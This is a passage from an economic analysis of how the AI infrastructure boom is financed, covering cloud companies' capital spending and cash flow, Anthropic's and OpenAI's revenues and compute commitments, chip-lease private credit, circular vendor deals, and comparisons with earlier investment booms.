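The argument that falling behind would be dangerous is hard to test, since we can't see what would have happened to a company that held back. Microsoft's results come closest to supporting it. According to ARPU, revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew 43% to more than $100 billion a year, while the company still took in more cash than it spent. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, by contrast turned negative for a quarter. Even if every company is right about the danger, together they could build more than customers will pay for, and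 no single company's results would reveal that.

The cloud companies also said they had already sold the capacity they were building. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October 2025 that demand had exceeded capacity for several quarters and would continue to. Andy Jassy of Amazon said Amazon was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it. They were right about 2026. In *AI泡沫破了吗？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 reports that Jassy told the investor Ben Horowitz in October that he didn't expect normal supply before the end of 2028. Horowitz's firm invests in AI infrastructure, so he had reason to welcome the news, but Anthropic's $5 billion of short-notice purchases in one quarter also point to a real shortage.

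Even with a shortage, final customers may not be able to support the spending. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute this year, far more than it was earning in the spring, and investors pay the difference. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told Fortune that the profits of the AI boom come from investors' capital rather than from customers. That describes OpenAI's spending well, but it no longer fits Anthropic's.

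Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offers another reassurance, describing the company's data centres as a "fungible fleet" in which it can move chips between training, inference and other work. Zuckerberg has similarly said that Meta could use surplus chips in its advertising business. Nobody has had to do this on a large scale, because there has been no surplus. Moving chips to other work would help a company whose own AI products failed while demand elsewhere stayed strong. If demand for AI fell everywhere at once, search and advertising could hardly use a trillion dollars' worth of chips.

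### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. The growth rates in its November 2 filing imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which would still more than quadruple revenue if sustained for a year. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

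Investors have seen more favorable numbers. 鲍 reports an "adjusted" operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which would be a profit of nearly $1.9 billion, but the company left out some costs to get that figure. Adjusted figures are useful for following a trend, but the loss in the filing better measures whether revenue covered the spending.

OpenAI is further from breaking even. According to press reports, its 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, which is about $21 billion less than the $34 billion of costs in the leaked accounts. In March 2026 the company said it was bringing in $2 billion a month.

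Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't directly comparable because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. If a customer paid Microsoft $100 for an OpenAI model in 2025 and Microsoft passed on $20, OpenAI would have recorded only the $20 as revenue. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the service the customer buys. The difference makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's but doesn't affect either company's profit or loss.

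### Can each model pay for itself?

Dario Amodei has explained why a healthy AI company might lose money every year. In August 2025 he asked John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, to imagine a model that costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion on a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. That year it spends $10 billion on a third. The company loses $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, even though the first two models each bring in twice what they cost.

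The general rule is simple. Let *C* be the cost of the current model, *r* the multiple of that cost it earns back after the expense of serving customers, and *g* the multiple by which the next model costs more. If each model earns its money in the year after its training, the company's result for that year is:

profit = *C* × (*r* − *g*)

A model pays for itself if *r*, the multiple of its training cost that it earns back, is above 1, but the company makes money only if *r* is also above *g*, the factor by which training costs grow each year. In Amodei's example, *r* is 2 and *g* is 10. If training costs instead grow 3.5-fold a year, a company whose models earn back twice their training cost still loses 1.5 times the cost of its current model. It becomes profitable once training costs grow less than twofold a year.

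Anthropic's accounts support the argument. It spent about $6 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. If serving customers still took less than a third of its compute spending in the third quarter, it had at least $13.7 billion of that quarter's revenue left after serving them, more than twice what it spent on R&D compute in the first half. Anthropic still made a loss in the third quarter because it also spent at least $6.6 billion on R&D compute and roughly $7.7 billion on everything else, such as pay and the cloud partners' share.

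Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 earned about $3 billion after serving costs in its roughly four months as the company's main model. That was less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on R&D in the four months before the model's release.

How easily the argument fails depends mostly on prices and how long a model keeps selling. A hypothetical model might cost $3 billion to develop, bring in $10 billion in revenue over a year, and cost $4 billion to serve.

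| What happens | Sales | Left after serving costs | Gain or loss on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $10 billion | $6 billion | +$3 billion |
| Prices fall by 30% | $7 billion | $3 billion | zero |
| A rival replaces it after six months | $5 billion | $3 billion | zero |
| Both | $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |

Slower sales growth hurts the developer one model later. Suppose it has committed $10 billion to the successor and again keeps 60% of sales after serving costs. The successor then needs $16.7 billion in sales to break even. If sales grow by half, to $15 billion, the developer loses $1 billion. It can respond by spending less on the next model, but only if it hasn't already signed contracts for the computing.

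The answer also depends on what we count as the cost of a model. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts the training cost of a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion and thinks a developer needs about $10 billion from inference to recover it, according to 董's *顶尖风投a16z*, also on Wallstreetcn. But if the final run is 10% to 23% of R&D compute, as at the three companies for which we have data, a model that earns twice the cost of its final run has covered less than half of the R&D. Anthropic earns back the cost even when all its R&D compute is counted, so its case is more persuasive than Amodei's example.

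### Zitron and Marcus

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, argues that the business can't work. An ordinary software company can add a customer at almost no cost, but an AI company pays for computing every time somebody asks a question, so growth raises its costs as well as its revenue. Fixed-price subscriptions lose money on the heaviest users, who may leave when the price rises. Zitron also thinks OpenAI has promised suppliers more than anyone can finance. In a 2026 interview with The Tech Report, he said that raising a quarter of the money would not be enough.

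*Portents Of Doom*, a blog post from July 2026, argued that AI companies could no longer afford the subsidies that had inflated demand, and that business customers were having second thoughts as the subsidies shrank. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the quarter that began that month. Its reported adjusted gross margin is 85%, meaning that serving customers used only about 15% of revenue, so on average it is not selling below the cost of computing. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that selling access to models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt of data centre. The same gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Few developers can be doing that well across all their capacity, but the gap leaves a lot of room for price cuts.

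Zitron's argument still counts against OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing, but his timing has been poor. Zitron (2024) already described "the slow deflation of the bubble" in *Pop Culture*, and Nvidia's data-centre sales have roughly quadrupled since.

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to Be a Dud?* (August 2023) that models which make things up can't do most valuable work, so revenue might never justify the companies' valuations. He later predicted that many developers would reach the same level, because they all use much the same methods, and that price wars would keep profits small.

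Marcus was wrong about demand. Programmers can test the code a model writes, so they could tolerate mistakes that would be unacceptable elsewhere, and the models have since become much more reliable. His prediction about profits has been more accurate. OpenAI loses money and Anthropic roughly breaks even, while Nvidia made $65.3 billion in its latest quarter. So far the chip seller has made most of the money, despite strong demand for AI models.

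### What business customers get for their money

The best evidence that customers are satisfied is that they keep buying more. 鲍 reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total, even counting those who left. Investors made the figure public on a podcast shortly before the share sale, and a few very large accounts could explain much of it. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies try AI once and give up.

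In *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The answers predate most of Anthropic's growth, so they may already be out of date.

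The two findings can both be true if a minority of customers gets most of the benefit. Cahn wrote in *AI in 2026*, in December 2025, that AI had two hugely successful products, ChatGPT and coding tools, while big companies that tried to build their own systems were tired and disappointed. Software teams can measure what they gain and have increased their spending very quickly, but they can't provide $600 billion a year by themselves. Much of the rest would have to come from the kinds of companies that told Yotzov and colleagues they had seen no effect.

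## Who is financing the spending, and what could make them stop?

Until this year, the largest cloud companies paid for most of the AI build-out with cash from their older businesses. In the third quarter of 2026 that cash was no longer enough, and the build-out now also depends on bond buyers, private lenders and new shareholders. These investors are still paying. Anthropic raised almost $120 billion in November, two weeks after a severe fall in technology shares. But the developers will need this kind of funding for years to meet the contracts they have signed.

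### The cloud companies' cash

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their plans for all of 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. The total is $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January's plans. The companies have mostly described their 2027 plans in phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion that year.

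In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the capital spending of five hyperscalers (these four and Oracle) with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing. Spending was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

In the first nine months of the year, the five companies spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*). A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. The shortfall arose in the third quarter. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), an article by a Chinese financial newspaper, shows that Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than it took in, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Together the four were about $26 billion short, not counting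 Oracle, which Epoch AI had already found to be overspending in June.

Epoch AI was right about the total but too optimistic about Alphabet and Meta. On its trends, Alphabet would have run short in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet's shortfall was partly due to a $5.2 billion European fine. The total could turn positive again in the fourth quarter, when Amazon collects much of its cash. But 王 reports that the credit-rating agency S&P expects the big spenders to run short in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

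### Bonds and new shares

The companies first saved money by cutting share buybacks 83%, to $13.6 billion in nine months. They also turned to outside investors. Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of shares in June, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). In October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bonds since 2017, although it could still pay for its data centres out of cash flow. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

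All five are still profitable, partly because they deduct the cost of a data centre from profit over the years it is in use. Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But the companies now need investors' consent to keep growing at this pace. Meta's shares fell 7% in a day when it raised the lower end of its spending plan, even though its revenue beat forecasts.

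### Leasing chips on someone else's credit

Developers such as Anthropic have much shorter records than the cloud companies, so lenders want more protection. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which cost about $35 billion. A new company, set up only for this deal, is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, which are mostly investment funds and insurers. Lending like this, outside the banks and the public bond market, is called private credit.

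| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom share the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover losses on the A loans up to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying while it still owed the full amount, and the used chips sold for $15 billion, the A lenders would get all of that plus the remaining $15 billion from Broadcom. The B lenders would get nothing, which is why they charge more.

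Anthropic's data centres are financed in a similar way. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack, which rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic, stops paying. Meta also uses outside money, paying only 20% of the $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease once they are built.

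Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The Information, however, says capital has become the main bottleneck. Its article introduces a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips and must raise a lot of money themselves.

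Epoch AI has the better evidence for the near term, but its example also suggests a possible limit on this kind of financing. Lenders accepted Anthropic's credit without a guarantee for only 13% of the chip loan. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that could require almost $700 billion, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion if it backed the same share. Lenders seem unlikely to accept such a large guarantee from one company. Later deals will need more guarantors, or lenders willing to rely on the developers' own credit.

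### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven business partners, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

The IPO price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the public sale raised more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had raised in June. The valuation was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion mentioned in *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026), which also reports that OpenAI has cut the valuation it is seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion.

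The new shareholders have little power to slow the spending. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust chooses most of the board. Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to sell more.

### What the developers have promised to spend

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that someone would lose a phenomenal amount of money. He also said OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. That November, when OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, he put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The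 two figures cover different periods, so we can't tell how much of the difference reflects a cut in planned spending.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, forecast in August 2025 that the world would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. Nvidia's finance chief later described this as a yearly rate, which would require spending to triple or quadruple from its present pace of about $1 trillion a year. If the forecast were a running total, the industry would reach it around 2028 at that pace. Huang has an interest in the forecast, since he estimates that Nvidia receives about $35 billion of the $50 billion to $60 billion that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs.

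Anthropic's compute commitments are the best documented. A filing in early November put them at $895.4 billion, and the updated total is $900.9 billion, stretching to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
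| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic can't easily get out of most of its AI commitments. Only $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total depends on conditions or can be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computing.

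Anthropic looks able to meet its commitments in the first year, since its revenue is running at $68 billion a year and it has just raised well over $100 billion. The harder period is from late 2027 to 2030, when the commitments come to about $117 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing now, it would fall short of that by about $49 billion a year, before counting staff pay. At the third quarter's growth rate, revenue would pass $117 billion a year within two quarters.

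Developers order computing years ahead, and Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that misjudging revenue growth by a single year could bankrupt a company. For example, a developer with revenue of $70 billion might expect it to triple in each of the next two years, to $630 billion, and order $400 billion of computing for the second year. If the growth comes a year late, second-year revenue will be $210 billion, leaving the developer $190 billion short, which is more than Anthropic raised in its record share sale.

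Amodei says Anthropic protects itself by planning for a scenario near the tenth percentile of its growth forecasts. Such caution leads to a shortage when growth is strong, which is consistent with the company's expensive short-notice purchases this summer.

### Suppliers that pay their customers

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of data centres. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. Huang estimated that OpenAI would need about $35 billion of Nvidia's products per gigawatt. For each gigawatt, then, Nvidia would buy $10 billion of OpenAI shares and sell $35 billion of equipment to OpenAI or its landlords. The other $25 billion would have to come from customers or lenders. This is circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys its products.

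Critics compare the plan with the telecom boom of the 1990s. The equipment maker Lucent promised customers about $8 billion in loans to buy its equipment. When many of those customers failed, Lucent lost its money and its sales. Nvidia's sales could likewise look stronger than they are if its own money pays for some of them.

Nvidia responded in a November 2025 memo to analysts that it doesn't rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue, that its investments are small compared with its sales, and that customers pay within about 53 days. Lucent made loans, while Nvidia planned to buy shares in OpenAI, which will be worth a great deal if OpenAI succeeds. Broadcom's guarantee of Anthropic's lease is closer to what Lucent did, and much larger.

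In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI as part of an ordinary funding round. Huang said in March that Nvidia would probably not invest the full $100 billion it had planned.

OpenAI agreed in 2025 to pay Oracle about $300 billion for computing over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Oracle has to build the data centres and buy the chips before most of that money arrives, so it borrows. In February 2026 it said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year from lenders and shareholders. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still have to repay its debt.

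AMD, Nvidia's main rival, offered OpenAI the right to buy 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if OpenAI deploys six gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of them $600. At $600, the shares would be worth $96 billion. In effect, AMD is offering a discount at its other shareholders' expense. Meta signed a very similar deal with AMD in February 2026.

Anthropic's financing is circular too. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. Its seven partners invested $26 billion in November, more than a third of what Anthropic has committed to pay in the year to September 2027. But other investors bought $93.5 billion of shares at the same price, so the partners' investment alone can't explain the valuation.

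### The warnings and the autumn falls

In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that the share prices of AI companies looked stretched. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, compared valuations with those of the internet boom. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a crash could hurt shareholders but probably wouldn't cause a financial crisis, because companies were paying for AI with cash rather than debt.

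That reassurance is weaker now. In late November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters. It warned that trouble in one part of the system is more likely to spread to others. If a developer defaults, the losses could reach its landlord, its landlord's lenders and the chip company that guaranteed its lease.

Share prices had already fallen by then. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5, leaving it about 12% below its October record. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political opposition to data centres. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Turmoil at Nvidia added to the uncertainty. Huang left in November, and the company reinstated him the same month.

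A fall in share prices makes it harder for a developer to raise more money, though it doesn't directly take away money the developer already has. The developer must sell more shares to raise the same amount, lenders ask for higher interest, and a chip company's guarantee is worth less if that company is in trouble too.

Higher interest alone probably wouldn't stop the build-out. The B lenders in Anthropic's chip deal charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. If the owner of a one-gigawatt data centre borrowed its full $38 billion cost and paid that much extra interest, its yearly costs would rise by about $1 billion, or an eighth. A developer with fast-growing revenue could afford that. The build-out would suffer much more if lenders refused to lend at any reasonable interest rate, or if the cloud companies cut their own spending to please shareholders.

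If investors lost confidence, a developer short of money would still have to pay for the computing it had ordered, so it would probably move chips from experiments and training to serving paying customers. That could happen within months. The effect on the size of the largest runs would take longer, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. A loss of confidence now would mostly prevent the clusters due in 2028 and 2029, when a $10 billion run would otherwise become likely.

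### Railways, fibre and the dot-com boom

| Boom | Size relative to GDP | Use of debt | How long the assets last |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 7% at the peak | Mostly shares, which investors paid for in instalments | Many decades |
| American telecoms and fibre, 1990s | About 1% at the peak | Heavy | Decades for the cables |
| Dot-com boom | Investment rose by 1.2% of GDP, 1995 to 2000 | Mostly shares | Few lasting assets outside telecoms |
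| AI, 2026 | About 2.3% | Moderate but rising | Three to seven years for chips, decades for buildings |

The railway figure comes from the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, the telecom figure from the investor Paul Kedrosky and the dot-com figure from Gourinchas. The AI figure is the four largest companies' planned spending divided by American GDP. It is only a rough guide, because these four companies spend some of the money abroad or on things other than AI, and other companies build data centres too.

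AI is therefore already a bigger investment boom than fibre was, but much smaller than the railways. It still carries less debt risk than fibre did, because the cloud companies pay for most of the investment with their own cash. WorldCom, a telecom company with about $41 billion of debt, went bankrupt in 2002.

AI's biggest disadvantage compared with the telecom boom is that its assets don't last as long. After the telecom crash, other companies bought the unused fibre cheaply and used it for many years. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical investment into servers and network equipment, which it expects to last six years. After an AI crash, surviving developers could train models on cheap second-hand chips for a while, but somebody would soon have to pay for new ones.

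### How China pays for its developers

Chinese developers work with much less money. Epoch AI finds that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Most of the investment comes from large technology companies. In February 2025 Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Alphabet spent almost that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026, according to the Financial Times. DeepSeek's early funding came from the profits of its founder's hedge fund.

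Smaller developers have turned to the stock market. MiniMax and Z.ai raised a combined total of roughly $1.2 billion in their Hong Kong listings, about 1% of what Anthropic raised in November.

The Chinese government also launched a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in 2025. The chip fund it set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), but it is for factories and equipment, so it helps AI developers only indirectly. Local governments subsidise computing and electricity.

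A loss of confidence on Wall Street would hurt these sources unequally. State funds and ByteDance's profits depend little on American investors, and since January 2025 American rules have barred many private investments in Chinese AI developers. But the rules exempt listed shares, and Hong Kong attracts investors from all over the world, including Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, which was among the early buyers of MiniMax's shares. Alibaba also sells bonds to foreign investors, and its cash flow turned negative in 2025 as it spent more on AI and on a price war in food delivery. A crash in the United States would probably make it harder for MiniMax and Z.ai to raise money, while the largest Chinese companies could keep spending at their present level, which is much lower than that of their American rivals.
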